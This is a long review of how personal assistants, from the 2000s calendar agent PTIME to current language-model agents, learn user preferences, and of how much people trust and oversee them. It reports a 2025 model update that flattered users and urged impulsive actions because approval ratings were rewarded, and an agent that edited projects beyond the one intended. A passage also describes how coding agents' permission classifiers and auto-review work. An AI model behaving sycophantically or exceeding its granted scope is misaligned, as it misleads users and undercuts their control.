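MovieLens had to ask for a new guess about each movie. A calendar assistant called PTIME (Personalized Time Management) asked users once, at the start, about their general preferences, and then adjusted the answers based on the schedules they chose. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, built PTIME in the 2000s as part of CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded CALO, and 22 organizations contributed to it. According to *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), the project's spin-outs included Siri.

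### Asking first

PTIME was meant for meeting requests that nobody can satisfy in full. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who wants 90 minutes with two colleagues on Tuesday afternoon, but the three have no 90-minute slot in common then. One person would settle for 60 minutes that afternoon, while another would prefer the full 90 minutes that morning.

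To find out what such choices depend on, the researchers interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI, and had them record their meeting requests for a week. People considered much the same factors but ranked them very differently. Some also had rules whose reasons a calendar would not show, such as keeping Friday afternoons free for childcare.

New PTIME users went through a series of panels. In one, they sorted seven criteria into four groups by importance. The criteria included the meeting's time, its length, who could attend, and whether it overlapped with other meetings. Users could skip any panel, and if they skipped them all, PTIME weighted every criterion equally.

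PTIME turned the answers into numerical weights. If some answers contradicted others, it loosened or dropped statements until the rest were consistent. It did not consult users about these changes, because Berry and colleagues thought consulting them would cause more confusion than it was worth. PTIME's record of a stated preference could therefore differ from what the user had said, even before any learning took place. The researchers also warned that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences or create new ones.

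### Scoring a compromise

PTIME scored each possible schedule from 0 to 1 on every criterion and combined the results. For two criteria, time of day (*t*) and freedom from overlap (*f*), the formula is:

score = *a*ₜ*t* + *a*𝒻*f* + *b* × min(*t*, *f*)

The first two terms are an ordinary weighted sum, and the last depends on whichever criterion the schedule satisfies less well. A positive *b* means the user wants both criteria satisfied together, while a negative *b* means that doing well on one largely makes up for doing badly on the other. The invented schedules below show why this term matters.

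| Schedule | Time of day | Freedom from overlap | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, *b* = 0 | Weights 0.3 and 0.3, *b* = 0.4 | Weights 0.7 and 0.7, *b* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, large overlap | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Late afternoon, no overlap | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Early afternoon, some overlap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No weighted sum could rank the early afternoon above both other options, because its score would always be the average of theirs. PTIME therefore needed the extra term to represent someone who likes compromises. With seven criteria, it used seven weights and 21 numbers for the pairs, or 28 in all. It ignored interactions among three or more criteria to keep the calculation manageable.

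### What one choice changes

PTIME typically displayed ten schedules. It mixed those with the highest scores and some that were deliberately different, since the weights were probably imperfect. When the user picked one, the program treated this as evidence that the user preferred it to the others, and revised a second set of weights learned only from such choices. It then combined the two sets:

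weight used = α × stated weight + (1 − α) × learned weight

The designers had α shrink over time, so that PTIME relied more on choices the longer someone used it.

Suppose Ana, the invented employee, says that time of day matters more to her than overlap, which gives stated weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Her learned weights start at 0.5 each, α is 0.8, and *b* is zero. PTIME therefore uses weights of 0.66 and 0.34 and ranks the morning meeting above the late-afternoon one, but Ana chooses the later one.

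PTIME learned with a support vector machine, which fits weights to rank chosen schedules above rejected ones. A simpler rule shows which way the weights move. It subtracts the rejected schedule's values from the chosen one's, giving −0.8 for time and +0.8 for overlap, and adds a quarter of each difference to the learned weights. The learned weights become 0.3 and 0.7, so the weights PTIME uses shift to 0.62 and 0.38. The morning still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.50, because one choice has not outweighed what Ana said.

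Suppose Ana uses PTIME for some months without facing this tradeoff again, and α falls to 0.4. The weights become 0.46 and 0.54, and the late afternoon now scores higher, 0.63 to 0.57. PTIME has reversed its ranking without any new evidence from Ana about the tradeoff. Perhaps she chose the late afternoon only because the overlapping meeting was with an important client. It would be safer to reduce α based on how many informative choices the user has made rather than how much time has passed.

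Ana's choice was informative because she passed over a higher-ranked schedule. PTIME's learning method came from earlier work by Joachims on search clicks, and it had a problem that also arises with clicks. A person may take the first acceptable schedule without looking at the rest, but PTIME would still count the lower schedules as rejected. Joachims and colleagues' rule for search results would have avoided this, because it compares a clicked result only with those above it.

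### Satisfied users, uncertain learning

Berry and colleagues tested the learning method in artificial experiments, where it converged on a given set of preferences as long as the feedback was consistent. They also studied real users and tried to compare the preferences people had entered on the panels with their "true" ones, but the correlation was weak. They could not show that weights based on a person's answers worked better than random weights.

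Learning from choices had mixed results. The learned weights did not accurately reproduce users' full ranking of schedules, as measured by Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. But the program did become good at suggesting the schedules people liked most, which matters more for a scheduling assistant than ordering the lower-ranked options correctly. The researchers had too little data from practical use to show that the weights converged on what users wanted. They also did not report how far the learned weights moved from the stated ones, so the results don't show which set was closer to users' actual preferences.

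Users were still satisfied. They found the options reasonable from the start and thought PTIME became more trustworthy over time. An acceptable schedule was usually among the first three, but this may not be good evidence for the ranking. If four of ten schedules are acceptable, a random order puts at least one of them in the top three 83% of the time. Even with only two, it does so 53% of the time.

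Learning could therefore make little visible difference, as Berry and colleagues recognized. They concluded that even poor weights did not reduce satisfaction in typical use. Much of PTIME's value may have come from searching everyone's calendars for workable times, which would have been useful without any model of the user's tastes.

### Six years of measuring learning

CALO's purpose was to advance research on learning, so its evaluations focused on how much learning improved performance. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, explains that these experiments ran in a controlled environment meant to simulate a period of real use. In retrospect, the team thought it had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and easy to use.

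RADAR, a parallel project at Carnegie Mellon, also made learning its main goal. According to *The RADAR Test Methodology*, an assistant "learns in the wild" if it picks up knowledge in the course of daily use, but not if it is spoon-fed information. By this definition, PTIME's learning from choices would count, but its opening questions would not. That distinction makes sense for a test of machine learning, but users have no reason to care whether a correct preference came from their choices or from a question, except that one may take more effort.

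The PTIME team needed data from daily use to show that the assistant learned, but people would not use it every day until it worked well enough to replace their existing calendar. Participants in a laboratory can work through invented requests, but they do not have to follow the resulting schedule. Yorke-Smith concluded that researchers need to test systems in real use whenever a laboratory cannot reproduce what affects people's behavior, and should budget for the considerable extra development this requires. Whether such a test succeeds depends on how easily people can adopt the system.

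Another of his lessons is to test the parts separately from the whole. Satisfaction with PTIME did not show that its preference learner worked, nor would a learner's convergence in simulation have shown that anyone wanted the assistant.

The group's later work focused more on everyday use. *Emma* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2008) described a calendar assistant that worked with commercial calendar software and was in use at SRI. For *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) asked prospective users what kinds of help they wanted and redesigned a calendar tool in response. They found that usability affected whether people adopted such a tool and kept using it, and advised designers not to neglect simple problems.

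### The cost of handing work over

Even an assistant that learns well may not save its user effort. In *Delegating to software agents* (1997), Milewski and Lewis drew on research into how managers delegate to people, and argued that delegating to software creates similar work for the user, who has to explain the job, check its progress, and deal with mistakes. People may sensibly keep a task if delegating it would take more work than it saves.

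For example, suppose arranging a meeting takes Ana five minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends two minutes explaining what she wants and one minute checking the result, which saves two minutes. But she misses some mistakes, and each takes 20 minutes to fix. The agent saves her time only if she misses a mistake in fewer than 10% of meetings. If the agent learns enough about her preferences to cut the explanation to one minute, that limit rises to 15%. Learning can therefore make delegation worthwhile even if the agent gets no more accurate.

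*PEARL* notes that human assistants also have to resolve calendar conflicts using incomplete signals about what the person they work for values, and that their judgments can drift from that person's preferences.

### What CALO's users said about trust

How much of an agent's work people check depends partly on how much they trust it. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. They called trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead people to depend on a system for things it does badly, and distrust can lead them to turn down help that would have been good enough. People can also rely on an agent they do not trust, for example when they have no time to check its work.

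CALO raised this issue because it could carry out whole tasks as well as suggest meeting times. The main example in McGuinness, Glass and colleagues' *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* is buying a laptop, which requires the agent to get three quotes, obtain approval and send the order to the purchasing department. The researchers built a system that let the user ask why the agent was taking any of these steps. The system might answer that getting quotes was part of buying the laptop, then offer follow-up questions about which sources it had used or why it had not finished. To answer, it recorded which larger goal a step served, what had allowed the step to begin, and what still had to happen before the step could end.

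The same paper gives early results from interviews with ten people at SRI, who had each used a CALO agent for about two weeks. They varied widely in age, background and experience with the system. The interviewers followed a fixed script that included open-ended and ranking questions.

Most of the participants, technical and nontechnical alike, were wary of CALO because they could not see how it reached its decisions. Even when a result looked reasonable, they tried to verify it, fearing that CALO had based it on inappropriate information. They wanted explanations of its reasoning, and many also cared about the provenance of its information and procedures.

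In the fuller analysis, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) identified eight themes in what users said about trust and concluded that explanations could address most of their concerns. The themes included transparency, provenance, and users' sense that the agent ignored what they had told it. PTIME could easily have given this impression when it dropped a contradictory answer or let a stated preference fade.

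The interviews are good evidence of what made people uneasy and what they wanted to ask, but weaker evidence that explanations would help people calibrate their trust. The researchers had told participants beforehand that they would ask about trust, which may have made them more watchful. They also did not compare people who had explanations with people who did not. An explanation could make users trust every result more, including the wrong ones.

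Explanations are most likely to improve calibration when the user can check them. If PTIME showed Ana that it had ranked the late afternoon first because she once chose it to avoid an overlap, she could reply that the client had been a special case. If it showed only that the schedule matched her preferences, she might believe it but be no better at spotting a mistake.

### Does trust grow safely?

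PTIME's designers, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, suggested in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant* (2005) that if the program learned preferences reliably, users would come to trust it and it would need to consult them less often. Maes had made a similar case for handing control to agents gradually.

The later evidence does not support a close link between an agent's learning and its users' trust. PTIME's users reported growing trust, although its developers could not show that its weights were converging on what those users wanted. Trust may have grown simply because people became familiar with the program and found that nothing went badly wrong. In a study of 43 people who used spam filters at work, Cramer, Evers and colleagues found that many participants put a lot of effort into training their filters, but this training did not affect their trust.

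Even if trust did rise with accuracy, the result might not be safe. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 bookings, and its user checks 95% of the bookings and catches every mistake in those, so that one mistake gets through on average. The agent then improves until it makes only 5 mistakes in 100, and the user, with good reason, checks only half of its bookings. Now 2.5 mistakes get through on average, because the user leaves ten times as many bookings unchecked while the agent's mistakes have fallen only to a quarter of what they were.

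The user might still be better off, having saved 45 checks and missed 1.5 more mistakes. That is worthwhile if an unnoticed mistake causes less trouble than 30 checks, which is probably true for most meetings but perhaps not for a job interview or a flight. Users also adjust their trust only after an assistant's accuracy has changed. A user who stopped checking CAP, the Carnegie Mellon calendar assistant, after a good semester would have done so just before the new timetable made its predictions worse.

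None of these studies reported both how often people relied on an agent and how often it was right. Berry and colleagues reported satisfaction and the quality of the rankings, Glass and colleagues reported what users said affected their trust, and Cramer and colleagues related trust to training. Lee and See defined calibration, but nobody had applied their definition to a learning assistant's record with its own user.

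Comparing an agent's overall accuracy with the user's overall acceptance rate would not be enough. If 80 of an agent's 100 suggestions are right and Ana accepts 80, her reliance seems to match its reliability. But she may have accepted 64 of the right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, the average result if she picked 80 suggestions at random. She would then be overrelying on the agent in 16 cases and underrelying on it in another 16.

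To detect this, researchers would need to know both which suggestions Ana accepted and which were right for her. PTIME already recorded people's choices, but finding out which suggestions were right for them was much harder. Berry and colleagues gave the difficulty of uncovering users' true preferences as one reason their results were inconclusive.

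## Language-model agents that learn from edits, conversations and computer use

PTIME could represent a preference only if it fit the criteria its designers had chosen. An agent built on a language model can store a preference as a sentence, such as "keeps Friday afternoons free for childcare", and give that sentence back to the model with each new task. Users can read and correct the sentence.

Training also gives the model broad knowledge of how people write, plan and work. The MIT mail agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, whereas a language model can draw a plausible conclusion from one. A language model can also ask about anything in ordinary language, while earlier agents could ask only about a few fixed topics.

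An agent's plausible inference about a user's preferences may be false, or true but useless. Researchers have tested what agents infer from the edits people make to an agent's drafts, what they do on their computers, and what they say in conversation.

### The preference behind an edit

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method for writing assistants. When a new document arrives, CIPHER retrieves the preferences it recorded for the most similar earlier documents. The language model merges these into one description and uses it to write a draft. If the user changes the draft by more than a set amount, the model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. CIPHER stores this description for later documents without changing the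 model itself.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER using GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The user had a different preference for each of five kinds of document to summarize and four kinds of email. Its preferences included news stories retold for young children and encyclopedia pages summarized in bullet points. The assistant was not told which kind of document it had received. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

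| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. When the assistant applied a single description of the user's preferences to every summary, the user had to do 20% more editing than if the assistant had learned nothing, because a preference that was right for one kind of document made the others worse.

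Fewer edits did not always mean a more accurate description of the user's preferences. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the user's true preference for that kind of document than to those for other kinds. For emails, random guessing would pass this check 25% of the time. Among four versions of CIPHER, the one that left the user the least editing had the lowest pass rate, 36%, and the one that left the most had the highest, 49%. Results varied considerably between runs, so this reversal may be due to chance, but a low editing count is weak evidence that the agent has identified the preference.

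Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. In Gao and colleagues' test, the correlation between the accuracy of a description and the amount of editing was −0.43, where −1 would mean that editing fell in exact proportion to gains in accuracy. One reason the correlation wasn't stronger is that the same description can produce drafts with very different wording. They also pointed out that the agent's draft influences what the user writes. For example, someone who would have written three sentences from scratch may leave the agent's eight.

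PROSE learns from texts that people wrote without the agent. It writes its own version of a text, compares it with the original, revises its description of the writer, and tries again. It then splits the description into separate claims, such as "uses emojis", and scores each from −2 to 2 against several of the person's texts. With a cutoff of zero, PROSE would drop a claim that scored 2 on one email but −1 and −2 on two others, because its average would be −0.33. In tests with Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o models, PROSE improved writing quality by 33% over CIPHER.

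Like the MIT group's calendars, the user in these tests was simulated, with preferences the researchers had written down, so there was a definite answer to find. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit some of CIPHER's summaries. The three left 60% of them unchanged, compared with 77% of the summaries written from the true preference, but they were following preferences the researchers had assigned to them.

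CIPHER shares a weakness with the MIT meeting agent. If the user barely changes a draft, CIPHER records the preference it used for that draft as the user's own, even if the draft was merely good enough.

### Edits that add what the agent could not know

Real edits are harder to interpret than simulated ones. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits in the United States for which a language model had drafted notes from the recorded conversation. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. A doctor might add a recent laboratory result or something a colleague had mentioned. These additions may be correct, but a model trained to imitate them will learn to make up laboratory results.

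The real notes were private, so Jeong and colleagues built a public test from 5,821 hospital admissions. GPT-5.5 edited drafts to match the summaries that clinicians had written, and the researchers trained three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the edited versions. Training made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, Qwen's average fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

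When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions without knowing which model had written them. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

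It was harder to tell a clinician's personal habits from changes that would improve anyone's notes, a distinction an agent must make to learn one person's preferences. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the three experts who judged each edit were unanimous on only 16.

Suppose an assistant drafts an email for Ana, the invented employee, and she deletes the sentence "I could also meet on Friday." She would make the same edit whether she dislikes offering several options, wants to keep Fridays free, or has just heard that the client is away this Friday. The first two reasons are different preferences, while the third is a fact about one week.

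### What a screen shows about a person

An agent that can see more of Ana's computer might find the client's message and rule out the first two explanations. Eric Horvitz, whose Lumiere project had tried to estimate the goals of people using Excel, helped develop an approach that covers everything on the screen. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn screenshots, emails and other records into statements about the user. Each statement has a confidence score from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. For example, the statement that someone has received a wedding invitation might get a high confidence score, and the statement that they need to rent a suit a much lower one. When the model writes a new statement, it retrieves related ones and revises them.

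In the first test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails with Llama 3.3 70B. Each person then judged ten of the system's statements true or false, and on average they marked 76% of them true. In the second test, the system observed five people's screens for five days, using Qwen 2.5 VL 72B to transcribe the images, and 79% of the sampled statements were true.

Shaikh and colleagues also converted the confidence scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and checked them with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence in a statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For example, a true statement with a confidence of 0.6 has a squared difference of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A lower Brier score is better.

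The Brier score was 0.17 for emails and 0.28 for screens, and Shaikh and colleagues described both as calibrated. The scores are only weak evidence of this. A system that gave every email statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. For screens, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than the actual result. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than too much confidence in false ones. Participants also judged every email statement with the highest confidence to be true. But an agent that used the lower confidence levels to decide when to ask the user would often ask about things it had already got right.

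Accuracy is also a weak test of these statements, because a statement can be true without being useful. "P4 is an employee" of a certain company, for example, gives an assistant little information about what P4 wants. Simplified versions of the system that could not look up earlier statements were right 73–74% of the time, nearly as often as the full system, but people preferred the full system's statements when they compared the versions directly.

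Predicting what someone will do next is a separate task. In one example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a model correctly predicted that a person would switch between a cricket match and charts from a machine-learning experiment. As with Ana's news app, the prediction does not show whether the person was happy to watch the cricket or was trying to stop.

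### From actions to motives

Two teams at Stanford have tried to infer the reasons behind such behavior. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, groups observations from different applications, uses a language model to suggest possible motives for the behavior in each group, and then groups those motives to look for broader ones. For instance, it connected one person's habits of checking Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and peers' salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by outside measures.

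On scales from −3 to 3, people rated these conclusions much more revealing than statements from Shaikh and colleagues' method (averages of 1.17 and −0.37), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 and 1.72). The difference in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), so the deeper conclusions may well be wrong more often. But people thought an assistant that used them proposed actions that met their underlying needs better and were just as useful in the moment.

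One participant's results presented the conflict between his research and the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that anything was wrong. His screen activity could show how he spent his time, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that no amount of such evidence could show by itself which use of that time was a mistake.

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, therefore asked people about themselves. Their system, Tempo, began with twelve questions about topics such as roles, routines and sources of stress. It then used Gemini 3 Flash to infer long-term goals from a week of screenshots. The 14 participants rated 80% of the goals as accurate. A version without their answers did almost as well, at 79%. But including the answers raised from 73% to 87% the share of goals that reflected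 people's priorities rather than just what they happened to do.

Participants could also edit the goals. In one view, they could trace each goal back through the activities and actions behind it, and 93% found the system's reasoning clear enough, compared with 43% for a view that linked goals directly to screenshots. Participants who saw the reasoning still did not always know what to write in place of a wrong goal. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to offer alternatives.

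Several participants accepted goals without checking the evidence. Another said one version described her in terms she would never have chosen but should perhaps start using. PTIME's designers had warned that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and showing people a fluent description of their lives may change them even more. If reading a description leads people to agree with it, their agreement is poor evidence that the agent inferred it correctly.

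### What people say when they reply

People who talk to an agent often tell it directly that something is wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In half of all turns, the developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it. But many of these messages are weak evidence of preferences. Any developer would report that "the test still fails", while "don't rewrite the whole file" may express a lasting preference for small changes or a need specific to that file.

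*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined whether feedback in users' replies can improve a model. Most negative replies followed an unsatisfactory answer, so they carried information. Training on them raised scores on MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, but not on a harder benchmark. The researchers also had a strong model rewrite a weaker model's answers using users' complaints, but the results were not necessarily better than answers the strong model produced without the complaints.

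This result concerns the general quality of answers, where a stronger model may already know what it could have learned from a user's complaint. Being stronger doesn't help it know that a particular user dislikes long explanations. The title of a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), asserts that users' replies do add information.

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether an agent could use past conversations to serve the same person better. From 206 SWE-chat sessions with 13 developers, they used four-fifths of each developer's sessions to write a page of guidance on how that person liked to work. To reduce overgeneralization, they told the language model refining the guidance to keep a rule only if messages from at least two sessions supported it. Coding agents then attempted tasks from the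 remaining sessions with a simulated developer, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the results out of 100. The table shows the average scores when GPT-5.6 Sol, at low effort, both wrote the guidance and did the tasks.

| Guidance given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| From the developer's own sessions | 67.6 |
| From a randomly chosen other developer's sessions | 67.8 |
| From all developers' sessions together | 68.4 |

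A developer's own guidance helped no more than another developer's. Only guidance pooled across developers was significantly better than no guidance, and it worked equally well when the researchers left out the target developer's sessions. The researchers also compared personal guidance with no guidance in eight combinations of model and effort level, with GPT-6 Astra among the models. Personal guidance had the higher average in six, but only one difference was statistically significant. If guidance had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would be significant about a third of the time.

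Two computer science students checked 91 claims in the guidance against the conversations, and each found about 87% at least weakly supported. The agent had described the developers fairly accurately, but most of what it had learned either applied to other developers too or made no difference to the next task.

Personal guidance did help with tasks that resembled at least six of the developer's earlier sessions. On these tasks, it scored 10.2 points higher than no guidance, 8.9 higher than another developer's guidance and 5.7 higher than the pooled version. This fits Maes and Kozierok's condition that a learning agent needs repetitive behavior. But the result comes from only 12 tasks, and guidance drawn from similar sessions may contain knowledge about the work as well as the person's preferences.

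### When approval rewarded flattery

Users can also rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are explicit feedback, so they avoid the guesswork of interpreting an edit or a complaint. But in April 2025, they contributed to a failure that OpenAI had to reverse within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company released on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

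OpenAI trains its models by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favor agreeable responses. It believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

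An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the candid answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favors the candid answer when *w* is below one third and the flattering answer when *w* is above it, although neither signal has changed.

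Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, gave more weight to the users' approval, and launched the update. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

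This was a change to one model for all users, so it doesn't show that an agent had misjudged any particular person. But OpenAI said that its memory feature, which carries information about a user between conversations, sometimes made flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings probably recorded accurately which replies people liked when they read them, but they couldn't measure whether those people were glad of the advice a month later.

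### Remembering a preference that has changed

CAP and the MIT agents eventually discarded old examples, but a sentence in a language-model agent's memory can stay there indefinitely. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), what developers call an agent's memory is often little more than a set of indexed text files. If a user tells the agent to keep messages short and later asks for more detail, both instructions may be in the files. The agent then has to work out whether the second replaces the first, applies only to one project, or was a one-time exception.

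Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, argue that most memory systems leave this work to the agent when it retrieves the sentences, and that agents therefore often act on outdated or misapplied preferences. Their system stores each preference as a belief, along with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it is still current. Any new interaction can change it. The system did better than the other memory systems they tested on two benchmarks, PersonaMem-v2 and VitaBench 2.0, for two families of agents.

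Several benchmarks try to make such tests more realistic. *EvoArena* (2026) uses chat histories with a median of 597 messages, in which related preferences change over time. Some of its questions require the agent to resolve a conflict between two statements. Others are about how a preference developed and typically require the agent to connect six statements. *PERMA* (2026) spreads the evidence over many events and sessions, adds irrelevant and unclear messages, and tests the agent at different points. *MemoryCD* (2026) uses real people's histories across several areas of life, because what a person wants in one area may depend on what they have done in another.

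Earlier benchmarks were easier and may have overstated agents' abilities. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) concludes that agents with high scores on existing tests frequently fail to adapt to users over long periods. Even tests on real histories can miss this failure. Huang and colleagues divided their developers' sessions at random, not by date, so the guidance could draw on sessions that came after the task used to test it. They acknowledged that this assumes preferences stay the same.

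An agent can also mistake a temporary situation for a lasting preference. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants used the system only during her spring break, and its conclusions fit that week but not how she saw herself in general. Shaikh and colleagues found that some of their email-based profiles gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase. For one person, the system inferred a genuine interest from a phishing email and assigned that inference fairly high confidence.

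Requiring evidence from more than one occasion, as PROSE and Huang and colleagues did, would prevent some of these errors, but it also makes the agent slower to learn about rare tasks. If Ana writes to the board once a quarter, an agent that needs two examples can't learn how she likes those letters written until the second one, three months after the first. The requirement also wouldn't rule out a preference inferred from two examples in the same spring break.

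### First guesses about a new user

A language model's general knowledge helps most when the agent knows little about the user. Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their method, watched people's screens for just 24 hours before it began making suggestions. The five participants rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent. One participant was worried about moving to another city, and Gumbo worked backward from the moving date to plan a schedule within the budget.

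The same knowledge can lead an agent to fill gaps with what is typical of people who seem similar. Tempo's opening questions, meant to reduce errors about new users, did so overall but also caused some. The system sometimes relied too much on people's answers and described their goals more confidently than their behavior justified. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

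Such guesses become stereotypes when the agent applies a group's habits to someone who does not share them. Shaikh and colleagues warned that their system was built on models with known biases, and called for testing it in a wider range of situations before deployment. Their studies and Tempo's had between 5 and 18 participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' universities and acquaintances. These samples are too small, and the participants too alike, to show whether first guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others.

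Learning from edits can make a wrong first guess harder to correct. Suppose Ana prefers long emails, but 70% of people in her job prefer short ones, so her new assistant starts with a 70% probability that she does too. The assistant drafts two short emails, and she sends both unchanged because she is busy. In its model, people who prefer short emails leave short drafts unchanged 90% of the time, and people who prefer longer ones do so 20% of the time. After the two unchanged drafts, its probability that Ana prefers short emails rises to 98%.

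If busy people who prefer longer emails really leave short drafts alone 60% of the time, the correct figure is 84%. In the earlier example based on Horvitz's rule, an agent should act without asking only above 85%. The assistant would therefore still ask Ana what she prefers if it used the correct figure, but would never ask if it used 98%.

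## How much authority people give current agents, and whether it matches reliability

If an assistant is too confident about how long Ana wants her emails to be, she has to do a little editing. Agents that run commands, change files and send messages can do far more damage, so their developers have added rules about which actions need permission. Most of the evidence on how people use these rules comes from coding agents, because software engineers were the first to delegate to agents on a large scale.

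### Permission by type of action

OpenAI's documentation describes a sandbox, which limits what its coding agent, Codex, can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when Codex has to ask. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands there (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). It needs approval for anything else, such as using the network. The user can approve the action once or, according to OpenAI, approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

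Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users could list actions it was always allowed to take, or turn the requests off. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent reads files and edits the current project freely, while a second model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions before they run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way, and after three blocks in a row it asks the user. Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, but when Codex operates other applications through the screen, requests for access to an application still go directly to the user.

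Unlike the two confidence thresholds in the MIT agents, these rules are based on the harm an action could do and mostly ignore how likely the user is to want it. A coding agent may have to ask before deleting a file outside the project, even if it is almost certain the user wants the file deleted, yet it can make a doubtful edit inside the project without asking.

This makes permissions easier to predict and enforce, and they don't depend on the agent's assessment of itself. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

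Permission rules also produce many requests about harmless actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial products, found that users who want fewer requests often have only one alternative, an automatic reviewer they may have little or no control over.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people's oversight of agents changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.

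Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a sign of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

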